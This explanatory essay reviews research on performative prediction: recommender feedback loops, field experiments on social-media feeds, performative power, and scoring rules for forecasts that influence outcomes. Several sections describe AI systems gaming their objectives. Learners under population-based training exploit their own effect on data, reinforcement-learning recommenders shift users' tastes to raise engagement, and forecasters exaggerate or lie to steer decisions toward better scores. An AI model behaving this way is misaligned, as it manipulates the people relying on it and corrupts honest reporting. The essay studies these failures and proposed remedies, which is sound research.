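In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round and easy to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs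 often learned to predict more than 0.5, even though this is a bad prediction, because a program that happens to make it has easier data later, so it scores well and the training procedure copies it.

In another test, an agent could gain half a point immediately by an action that reduced its reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers trained the agents to maximize only the immediate reward, so they should have taken the half point. With Q-learning, a standard training method, agents in three of five runs gave it up 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that gives up the half point has usually done so in the previous round too, so it avoids the one-point loss. Q-learning then associates giving up the half point with high rewards. Designing a system to pursue only immediate rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that it will ignore its long-term effects.

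Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in systems that predicted more than about 60% of clicks correctly, presumably because weaker ones couldn't learn to benefit from changing users' interests. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of changing users would go to a different learner. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the news recommender.

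Krueger and colleagues say they designed the toy recommender so that showing an article always raises interest in its topic. Their finding concerns the training method, not human psychology. Real people also get bored. *CIRS* (2022) reports viewing records from 7,176 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou over one week in August 2020. Signs of satisfaction fell when the app repeatedly showed people similar videos. This evidence is observational, not experimental, but it gives reason to doubt that more exposure always creates more demand.

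### Penalising changes in preference

Many platforms now try to maximise engagement over weeks or months instead of the next click, often with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward. Such a program can increase its reward by changing users' tastes if some tastes bring more engagement than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that developers estimate these changes before deploying a system and penalise the unwanted ones.

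Carroll and colleagues start with records of what users saw and what they chose. They train a neural network on these records to infer each user's current preferences and predict how those preferences will develop. The developer can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change with a new recommender. To decide which changes are suspicious, the researchers compare the simulated preferences with the ones users started with and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations, which are a rough substitute for having no recommender.

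They tested this on simulated users whose choices were less random in some regions of taste than in others. The reinforcement learning system drove users into one of the predictable regions and scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a short-sighted system. But the items users chose were worth −0.08 by their original preferences, against 1.99 under the short-sighted system. Adding a penalty for shifting users' preferences raised that value to 6.21 and lowered engagement to 5.28.

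This loss of engagement is about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight, and it leaves the penalised system with less engagement than the short-sighted one that had no penalty. A firm that earns money from engagement would have a strong reason not to adopt the penalty. The researchers also designed the users in the test to be worth manipulating, and the method requires the developer to assume a rule connecting preferences to choices. If the rule is wrong, the system may treat an effect of placement as a change in taste.

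A harder objection is that people often welcome changes in their tastes. In an interview (Mineo 2026, *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says he likes recommendations that tell him about new books, but objects to those that exploit people's ignorance or behavioural biases. A penalty based on distance from earlier preferences can't distinguish between the two, so it would count against a recommender that introduced someone to a lifelong hobby. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and present their list of safe changes as deliberately cautious and incomplete.

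They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommendation systems manipulate people's preferences in practice. The evidence since then comes from simulations of whole platforms and from experiments on real people.

### Strong loops among users whose tastes never change

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users who each choose one item per round, guided by their own preferences and by the order of the recommendations. They tested four common kinds of recommender, based on overall popularity, item content, friends' choices, or patterns in everyone's past choices. They compared each with an ideal system that has perfect information about what every user will enjoy.

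The similarity between two users was measured as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. A recommender trained only once made similar users slightly more alike than they were under the ideal system, but the difference soon faded. When the recommender was retrained in every round, the difference kept growing, without making users enjoy their choices more. Users who benefited least from the system tended to be those it had pushed closest to their nearest neighbour.

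Each user's preferences are fixed throughout, so these results come entirely from placement and from models that count its effects as preference, not from changes in taste. The simulated users also know, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before they choose it, whereas real users often don't know that a song or film exists. Recommendations therefore have little to teach the simulated users, which makes it easier for the loop to do harm without offsetting benefits.

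Later simulations have found that each person's choices can become more varied while the population converges on fewer items. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a randomised experiment on Spotify found the reverse. Whether recommendations increase or reduce variety seems to depend on the algorithm and the setting, so a simulation of one platform is weak evidence about another.

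Weng and colleagues' own simulation uses much more real data. They used phone location records from Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago to simulate 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each area for about three years. The residents keep their real daily schedules, but an algorithm suggests places to eat that are within reach and still have room. Each week the researchers retrain the algorithm on the previous four months of visits, including those it caused.

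In the last six months, between 21% and 71% of the food venues had no visits from simulated residents, depending on the city and the algorithm. When the researchers trained the same algorithms only once, the range was 5% to 30%. They compared the two results for each algorithm and city, and attributed 55% to 75% of the loss to retraining. A venue that goes unvisited for long enough drops out of the data, and the algorithm stops recommending it. The losses were greatest in neighbourhoods that had few visits to begin with.

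The researchers also measured income segregation on a scale from 0, for a resident who shares venues equally with people from all four income groups, to 1, for a resident who shares them only with one group. The table shows their results for Boston. The accuracy score is higher when the venue a person actually visited appears nearer the top of the algorithm's list.

| What the algorithm recommends | Accuracy | Segregation | Venues left unvisited |
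|---|---|---|---|
| Places this resident visits most | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
| Places with the same visitors as this resident's usual ones | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
| Places that the most similar residents visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
| Places people generally go next from the last venue's area and type | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |
| No algorithm (real visits) | – | 0.291 | – |

The most accurate algorithm left people more segregated than they actually were, by 21% in Boston and 15 to 21% across the four areas. People tend to return to the same places, so an algorithm that recommends those places predicts their visits well. But people who follow its recommendations keep going to the same places, and retraining the algorithm then narrows their choices further. The three algorithms that rely more on other people's visits mix income groups better, but two of them send so many people to the same venues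 that others are left empty.

Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy that moves less popular venues up the list. In Boston it cut the number of unvisited venues by 54 to 75% and lowered accuracy by no more than 15%. It also reduced segregation under three of the four algorithms.

The figures of 15 to 21% come from the main version of the simulation, in which every resident follows the recommendations on every food trip and picks among the top 20 venues in proportion to the algorithm's scores. These residents have no tastes of their own that an algorithm could change. When simulated Boston residents followed the recommendations on only 25 to 75% of trips, the algorithms still ranked in the same order for segregation. A venue that no simulated resident visits would not necessarily fail as a business, because the simulated residents are only some of its customers.

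### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Experiments on real people have mostly concerned politics. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the experiment found no significant change in polarisation or other political attitudes.

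In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues left the algorithm on but showed people less content from sources that shared their politics. The change lasted three months and reduced such content by about a third, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center interview about the research. This change, too, had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

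A more specific fear is that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step to extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced system offered two videos from each side, while a slanted system offered three from the side of the video just watched and one from the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

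Liberals' choices were 6 percentage points more liberal with the slanted system than with the balanced one, and conservatives' choices were 12 points more conservative. Clicking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points between the two systems, so these shifts could have occurred without any change in taste. Participants also had preferences of their own, since they chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by clicking at random.

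Their opinions hardly changed. Most comparisons found no significant effect, although the experiments could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The two exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. A fourth experiment, in which people watched fixed sequences of increasingly extreme videos, also found no substantial effect on attitudes.

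### How much is the user's own choice?

Observational research on YouTube suggests that users' existing preferences play a large role in what they watch. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Homa Hosseinmardi and others that tracked a large representative sample of web users. Many views of political videos came from links on other sites rather than from YouTube's recommendations, and people who watched radical videos also tended to seek similar material elsewhere. Annie Chen and colleagues found that people who watched extreme channels were usually already subscribed to them.

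Other researchers use automated accounts that imitate viewers. Hosseinmardi's group used them and found that YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an extremist viewing history once the account switched to moderate videos. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) also cites an audit in which the system dropped a user's earlier preferences after a certain number of interactions. By contrast, Muhammad Haroon and colleagues concluded from 100,000 automated accounts that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content, although the increase in extremity along a chain of recommendations was small. Researchers can use automated accounts to measure what the software recommends, but the accounts have no tastes to change, so they provide no evidence about its effect on people.

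A subscription is also ambiguous evidence. It shows that a viewer chose a channel, but the viewer may first have found it through a recommendation. An experiment on X suggests that this matters.

### Turning the algorithm on and turning it off

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. They could then separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed and turning it off for people who had been using the algorithmic one.

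Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A shift of that size would make about 55% of those who switched more conservative than the midpoint of those who stayed. On one question, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how they felt about the parties.

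A possible explanation is that the algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. This also changed their chronological feeds, which consist of posts from followed accounts. The chronological feeds of users who had been switched to the algorithm would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never left the chronological setting. Turning the algorithm off does not undo those follows, much as lowering a person's risk score does not restore a job lost under strict supervision.

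This would help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram. Their participants had already used algorithmic feeds, so a chronological feed of accounts they had found that way might not have differed much in ways that matter for opinion. It would also mean that studies underestimate the role of recommendations when they attribute exposure to users' own subscriptions.

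However, only 24% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had been using the chronological feed. These users had chosen it over the default, and may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. For example, people who dislike algorithmic feeds may also react to them differently. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the contrast. The direction of the effect depends on what X was promoting in 2023, so it could differ on another platform or in another year.

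### Changing the most hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, targeted only posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, whereas switching a whole feed changes thousands of posts of every kind. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved these posts up or down the users' feeds for seven days, using a language model to identify them.

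People who saw about 91% fewer such posts than a control group rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. In the parallel experiment, people who saw about 23% more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The researchers compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but those changes were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

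Gauthier and colleagues found no such change in feelings about the parties, even after seven weeks. The two results are compatible because X's algorithm changed the mix of content much less selectively than Piccardi's extension did. The experiment with the extension shows how much an algorithm could change its users' attitudes, and X's algorithm may have been changing them less.

Neither change in the experiment had a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, so X would have lost little measurable engagement by showing fewer hostile posts. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than other political posts. A system trained to maximise engagement might therefore promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political ones.

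Immediate reactions point the same way. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes a study in which Twitter users said how they felt about each political side after reading individual tweets. They reported feeling worse about their opponents after tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after tweets from a chronological feed. A reaction to a single tweet may last only minutes, so this is evidence about the feed's content, not about lasting attitudes.

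### Why simulated loops look stronger than measured ones

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different outcomes. Chaney's and Weng's simulations measure what simulated users choose, and experiments also find clear effects on people's choices. Liu's slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched, and X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed. The small and null results are for attitudes, which neither simulation includes. Preferences do change in Krueger's and Carroll's simulations, but that change is built into the simulated users, so these simulations aren't evidence that it happens in people.

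Political attitudes are also a demanding test, because an adult's view of gun control or the opposing party has usually survived years of argument, and 23 minutes of video adds little to that. A liking for a kind of music, a sport or a style of cooking may be easier to change, and people have less reason to resist. The political experiments therefore leave mostly open whether recommendations change what people want to watch, hear or buy.

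The studies also differ in length of exposure. Weng and colleagues retrained their algorithms about 150 times, whereas Liu's participants watched for part of one afternoon. Liu and colleagues answer that the median exposure in comparable persuasion experiments was 101 seconds, and that many of those experiments found effects. This is a good reason to think that slanted recommendations don't persuade people quickly, but effects too small to detect can still add up. Suppose each session moves an opinion by 0.001 on Liu's scale. That would be too small for the experiments to detect, yet 100 sessions would move the opinion by 0.1 if nothing faded. If half of the accumulated change faded between sessions, the total would never exceed 0.002. No experiment lasting one session can distinguish these cases. The three-month null results from Facebook and Instagram are evidence against rapid accumulation,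 but only for people who already had years of exposure to an algorithm.

Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach both groups. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone else's feed stays the same, and so does the supply of posts. If an engagement-based algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and activists may write more of them, which people with chronological feeds would also see. Comparing the two groups cancels out this effect, just as alternating days in the Los Angeles policing trial cancelled out any distortion that had built up in the shared crime records. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the Facebook and Instagram experiments. To measure such effects, researchers would have to change the algorithm for whole communities at once, including the people who write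 the posts.

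## What happens when many people act on the same AI forecast or advice?

A forecast of light traffic can fill a road, but only if enough drivers act on it.

Suppose 2,000 drivers can choose between a highway and a side road, and every 50 extra cars add a minute to the side road's travel time. For each minute cut from the side road's forecast travel time, 5% of the drivers who use the forecast switch to that road. If 1% of drivers use the forecast, lowering it by ten minutes brings ten more cars to the side road and adds 12 seconds to the trip. If 60% use it, the same change brings 600 more cars and adds 12 minutes.

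The response function therefore has a slope of −0.02 in the first case and −1.2 in the second. With a slope of −1.2, the predictions for the third probation group kept swinging between extremes, and so would those of a traffic service that refits its model to each day's traffic. If 25% of drivers used the forecast, the slope would be −0.5 and the predictions would settle. The forecasting method is the same in every case, so a service that works well for its first users can fail because many more people start using it.

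A forecast's effect depends as much on whether people trust it as on how many people it reaches. If half of the 60% read the forecast but ignore it, the slope becomes −0.6 and the predictions settle again.

### Measuring a firm's influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed performative power as a measure of a firm's influence. For a population of N people, it is

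P = sup_f (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) describes what person u does now, and z_f(u) what they would do if the firm switched to algorithm f. dist measures the difference between the two, and E averages over chance. The sum divided by N is the average change per person, and sup_f takes the largest average change among all the algorithms the firm could use.

In the traffic example, z(u) could be 1 if a driver takes the side road and 0 otherwise. If the biggest change the service can make is to lower its forecast by ten minutes, its performative power is 600/2,000, or 0.3, when 60% of drivers use it, and 0.005 when 1% do.

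How much power an investigator finds depends on what they decide to count. A video site might have great power over the kind of videos people make for it and less over how long viewers watch. Hardt and colleagues also stress that evidence of power is not enough to show harm.

They prove that a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering. If a firm with performative power P simply trains its model on existing data, its error after deployment is at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L bounds how much the loss can change when the data move by one unit. The data produced by any two of the firm's models are at most 2P apart, and the proof uses this bound twice.

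Their findings on monopoly and competition come from a theoretical model in which people change their own records to get a favourable decision, as when a loan applicant pays down a credit card. Nobody will spend more on this than the decision is worth to them over their best alternative. If a loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant and the best alternative is worth $800, the applicant will spend at most $200. A monopoly can therefore have considerable power, but only if its service is better than the alternatives.

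Personalisation increases that power. A single cutoff mostly affects people just below it, since those above it needn't change and those far below it would find it too hard to change. A firm that can set a separate rule for each person can get everyone to change as much as they are willing to.

Competition can entirely remove a firm's power to change people's behaviour. If two firms offer identical services and customers always choose the better deal, each firm ends up with the least demanding rule it can afford. A firm that set a stricter rule would lose all its customers, and one that set a looser rule would lose money, so neither firm alone can change anyone's behaviour. This result assumes that customers switch for the slightest advantage, which seems unlikely when a service has stored years of their data.

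In another version of the setup, many firms share the customers equally. As the number of firms grows, their predictive models approach a stable model, because each firm is too small to gain from steering customers. If the firms coordinated, they would regain a monopoly's power and choose the performative optimum instead.

### How far a search engine can redirect clicks

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. One technical question in the case was how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it lower in the results.

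Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this in *An engine not a camera* with a browser extension that altered search pages before users saw them. For each new search, the extension randomly chose either the normal page or one of six altered versions. Three versions swapped two of the top three ordinary results. Of the other three, one hid shopping boxes, one hid shopping boxes and ads, and one hid both and swapped the first two results. The extension made its changes in about 40 milliseconds and recorded which position people clicked, but not what they searched for. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants contributed 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google.

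Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a loss of about 44%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. The Commission's investigation had found an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A simple algorithm that ranked results by clicks could therefore have kept any of these orders, which makes them all close to stable. But people were also responding to relevance, because Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there.

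The largest effect was on searches that normally bring up a shopping box. A result got 66% fewer clicks when it was second on a page with both ads and boxes than when it was first on a page with neither. With boxes but no ads, the drop was 53%. These searches made up only 3.2% of the recorded events, fewer than 2,000, so the estimates rest on much less data than the 44% for a simple swap.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then worked through what this could mean for a rival shopping site. They suppose that 80% of the visitors referred to the site come from Google, close to the highest share reported in the Commission's case. They also assume that 70% of those visitors arrive while the site is in one of the top two places. They take the loss to be 66% in first place and a fifth smaller in second, and cautiously use the smaller figure for both. The share of the site's traffic that Google could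 redirect is then

0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30.

Only the 66% figure comes from the experiment. If the site dropped one place without any change to ads or boxes, the 44% figure would apply and the result would be about 20%. The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, not a representative sample of search users.

The changes were small enough that early testers apparently didn't notice them. A search engine that made much larger changes might lose its users' trust and therefore some of its power. The Commission's investigation included an experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

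### Showing people predictions about themselves

A risk score can affect the person it describes, if that person learns of it. Bauer and Gill (2023) tested this in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* with 566 online participants who played the borrower in an investment game. The investor can keep 10 units of money or hand them over. If the investor hands them over, the borrower receives 30 units and may return any amount, including nothing.

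A machine-learning model used borrowers' answers to a questionnaire to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, which would leave the investor better off. It was right about 63% of the time in tests. Some borrowers played without any prediction. Two groups learned the model's prediction, and were told in one group that the investor had seen it and in the other that the investor had not. Two more groups were told the same about predictions based on human experts' judgement. To observe the effect of wrong predictions as well as right ones, the researchers asked borrowers what they would return under each possible prediction before revealing the real one.

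Borrowers without a prediction returned 12.15 units on average. The table shows what the others returned when the prediction came from the algorithm.

| Did the investor see the prediction? | Predicted to return more than 10 | Predicted to return 10 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| No | 13.22 | 10.45 |

Both predictions shifted behaviour towards what they predicted. The favourable prediction had about the same effect whether or not the investor had seen it. The unfavourable prediction had a larger effect when the investor had seen it and invested anyway, and this was the only case in which the average return fell below 10, as predicted.

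Bauer and Gill suggest this happened partly because the prediction gave borrowers a starting point for judging what people expected of them, and partly because borrowers could tell themselves that an investor who had ignored a bad prediction didn't expect much. Borrowers in that second situation thought the investor expected 5.79 units back, compared with 12.56 among those without a prediction. This excuse seems to depend on where the prediction came from, since overriding human experts did not have the same self-fulfilling effect as overriding the algorithm.

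The change came mainly from borrowers the algorithm had misclassified. Those whose questionnaire answers suggested that they usually repay favours returned 13.73 units without a prediction and 9.49 when the investor had seen a prediction that they would be selfish. Borrowers with the opposite tendency returned 9.41 units without a prediction and 12.46 when the algorithm wrongly predicted generosity. Correct predictions made no significant difference. Disclosure made mistaken predictions come true more often in this experiment, although lawmakers often require institutions to disclose scores so that people can challenge mistakes.

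Each unit was worth ten cents, so the borrowers were making decisions about small sums owed to strangers. Someone with a mortgage or a job at stake has stronger reasons for acting as they do, and may give less attention to a score. Asking the borrowers to respond to both predictions may also have made the difference between the two more noticeable.

Election forecasts also reach the people whose behaviour they predict. The economists of 1954 considered voters who switch sides, but a forecast might also affect who votes. Suppose a forecast gives a candidate 52% of the vote with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Her chance of winning is then about 90%, which sounds much safer than a 52% vote share. If 5% of each side's supporters decided the race was over and stayed at home, turnout would fall but the result would be the same. If 10% of her supporters and none of her opponent's stayed at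 home, she would lose by 46.8 votes to 48 for every 100 people who had planned to vote.

These numbers illustrate a possible mechanism and are not estimates of real effects. A forecast of a close race could equally raise turnout. Comparing people who read forecasts with people who don't would not show how forecasts affect turnout, because readers are probably more interested in politics and more likely to vote anyway.

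### Assistants that give everyone the same answer

An AI assistant that gives a million people the same answer, one at a time, can affect outcomes just as a published forecast does. The size of the effect depends on whether people follow the answer. In the research that Bauer and Gill review, people sometimes distrust algorithms that outperform humans and sometimes prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Their reactions depend on factors including their experience with the task and whether they feel they are losing control of the decision.

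Experiments show that predictions can also influence the judgements they estimate. Bauer and Gill cite work by Adomavicius and colleagues in which showing consumers a predicted rating for a product biased the ratings they later gave it, and recommendations changed how much they were willing to pay. These experiments used recommendation systems, so they don't measure how strongly today's AI assistants influence judgements.

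This example is conjecture, and its numbers are invented. If 10,000 people choose independently between two equally good shares, about 5,000 will buy each, and the difference from 5,000 will rarely exceed 100. If an assistant recommends the same share to 2,000 of them and they all buy it, the split becomes about 6,000 to 4,000. The extra buying may raise that share's price, which would make the assistant seem to have picked well even if its choice was arbitrary. An assistant that varied its answers would avoid this crowding, but the theory of performative power suggests that tailoring advice to each person also increases a firm's influence over them.

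Software that suggests prices can make its own mistakes harder to detect in a similar way. Suppose a tool estimates the rent for a type of flat at $1,100, and 80% of landlords charge that amount while the rest charge $1,000. The average rent is then $1,080, so the estimate looks $20 too high when it is actually $100 too high. Repeatedly retraining the tool on average rents would lower its estimate to $1,080, then $1,064 and then about $1,051. If only 20% of landlords used the tool, the estimate would fall to $1,020 and then $1,004. If every landlord used it, the average rent would match the $1,100 estimate, and the rents would show no sign of a mistake. Empty flats might reveal the mistake, but only if the developers included them in the data.

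Landlords who all rely on one tool resemble the coordinated firms in the theory of performative power. They might gain some of a monopoly's influence without making an agreement.

Personal agents, which buy and book things for their users, could strengthen these effects by acting on predictions without a person deciding each time. In the traffic example, 60% of drivers read the forecast and half of them ignored it, which kept the slope at −0.6. If agents chose the route for all of those drivers and always followed the forecast, the slope would be −1.2 and the predictions would no longer settle. Developers could reduce the problem by having agents use different forecasts or by spreading their users across several routes.

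### Why accuracy can't choose between two forecasts

When every landlord used the pricing tool, any estimate it gave would have matched the average rent. A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, and the same event can have several such forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, and a 95% chance if the forecast is 95%. The expected squared error of a self-consistent forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for both forecasts. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer the 5% forecast, under which the bank will probably survive.

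Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run. The probability of a run after a forecast of p is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The expected squared error is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%.

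But the forecast with the lowest error is that a run is certain, which is none of these. If the AI says this, the probability of a run becomes 94.6% and the expected error is 0.054. A forecaster that only minimized its error would therefore exaggerate the probability and make a run very likely.

Forecasters are often paid or trained with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to someone who reports what they really believe. Squared error, counted as a penalty, is one such rule. The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, the expected squared error is p² − 2pR(p) + R(p). Wherever this is lowest, other than at 0 or 1,

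p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½),

where R′(p) is the slope of the response function. The left side is the gap between the forecast and the truth. It is zero only if the slope is zero or the forecast is exactly 50%, so the best-scoring forecast is usually wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth proper scoring rules in general. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

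An AI trained in the ordinary way on past outcomes isn't directly rewarded for exploiting this. But Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists ways it could still happen. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might repeatedly keep whichever models score best, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises a related worry about AI systems that only make predictions. Even if such a system gave only self-consistent forecasts, it could in effect choose among them.

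### Changing how forecasters are scored

For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one. These rules penalise errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near 67% and a few cents for the same error near 50%, and an AI trained this way might be much less accurate near 50%. The rules still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

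Another option is to score only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, leaving out how hard the outcome is to guess. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that scoring with an unbiased estimate of such a gap rewards correct forecasts. For example, if two independent cases receive the same forecast p, the product of their two errors averages (R(p) − p)², where R(p) is the true probability given that forecast. This requires repeated cases, and a possible run on a bank is only one case. It also gives every self-consistent forecast the same score, so the forecaster still has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%.

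Users can also audit forecasters. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models experts who face audits and are penalized if they fail. Proper scoring rules still reward manipulation in this model, but Chan found a simple class of alternative rules that does not.

### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by predicting what will happen under each possible response. In a simplified Covid example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single forecast can then be right, but a forecast of "an outbreak without distancing, and none with it" is correct whatever officials do.

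This works only if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and if nothing unmeasured influences both the response and the outcome. It would be of little help with a bank run, because the response is depositors withdrawing their money, which is the run itself. The forecast would only be that there will be a run if there is one.

Forecasts of this kind also give forecasters a new way to manipulate decisions. Hudson recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker chooses between two options, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. If the forecaster falsely says that the first has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker will choose the second and never try the first, so nobody will discover the lie. The second option's result is easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected score under a standard logarithmic rule rises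 from −0.69 to −0.56.

The decision-maker could sometimes choose at random, so that any claim might be tested. This would occasionally mean taking an option that looks bad, which may be unacceptable in medicine or central banking. Another solution is to reward the forecaster based on how well things turn out for the decision-maker, but someone must then specify in advance how good every outcome would be.

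Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each by its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable option helps all the forecasters equally, so a forecaster can raise its score only by being more accurate than the others. Hudson proves that the decision-maker will choose the best option if the forecasters reach an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own forecasts. In small experiments, training with this scoring also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster than taking away the incentive to manipulate.

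The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. It also requires the decision-maker to believe the most favourable forecast for each option. With only two forecasters, the decision-maker can instead average their forecasts, which is easier to accept in practice and works for most ordinary preferences.

### Answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding an AI only for forecasts that nobody reads. On a small, random share of occasions, the system hides the forecast from everyone and scores it automatically once the outcome is known. On all other occasions, people read the forecast but the AI gets no reward. The AI therefore can't increase its reward by influencing readers, and maximizes it by predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

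They tested this with invented companies whose profits depended partly on the forecast. If a company would have made a profit of 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The AI learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be without a published forecast, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. With a published forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been without one, plus 60% of the forecast, so a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct for this company.

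The method also has practical drawbacks. The AI learns only from the hidden cases, and people must go through those cases without its help. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for instance, they must try the treatment when the answer is hidden. They also can't ask a second AI the same question and read its answer, because the first AI would then be predicting a world influenced by the second.

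*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a similar idea, asking a model to predict a world in which people ignore its output. It adds that this world should contain no other AI predictors that people listen to. This second condition is hard to meet when many people use similar assistants. Hiding one assistant's forecast of a bank run would make little difference if depositors could get the same forecast from another.

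Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the unread forecast describes the wrong world, because anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer. But if the forecaster must take its readers into account, there may again be several self-consistent answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that chooses among them by explicit, auditable criteria. For the bank, one criterion might be to publish the self-consistent forecast with the lowest chance of a run.

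Heitzig worries that a capable AI could learn to exploit any rule for choosing a single forecast, and proposes that it report a range instead. In simple cases, the range runs from the probability if no forecast is given to the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach. For the newspaper's bank, if the chance of a run without a forecast were 8%, the range would be 8% to 10%. If depositors were already nervous and that chance were 70%, the range would be 70% to 90%, although a forecast of 10% would also come true. Heitzig offers another version that includes every self-consistent forecast, but for this bank it would cover at least 10% to 90%, which would give depositors very little information.

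## Why can accuracy tests miss these effects, and which tests find them?

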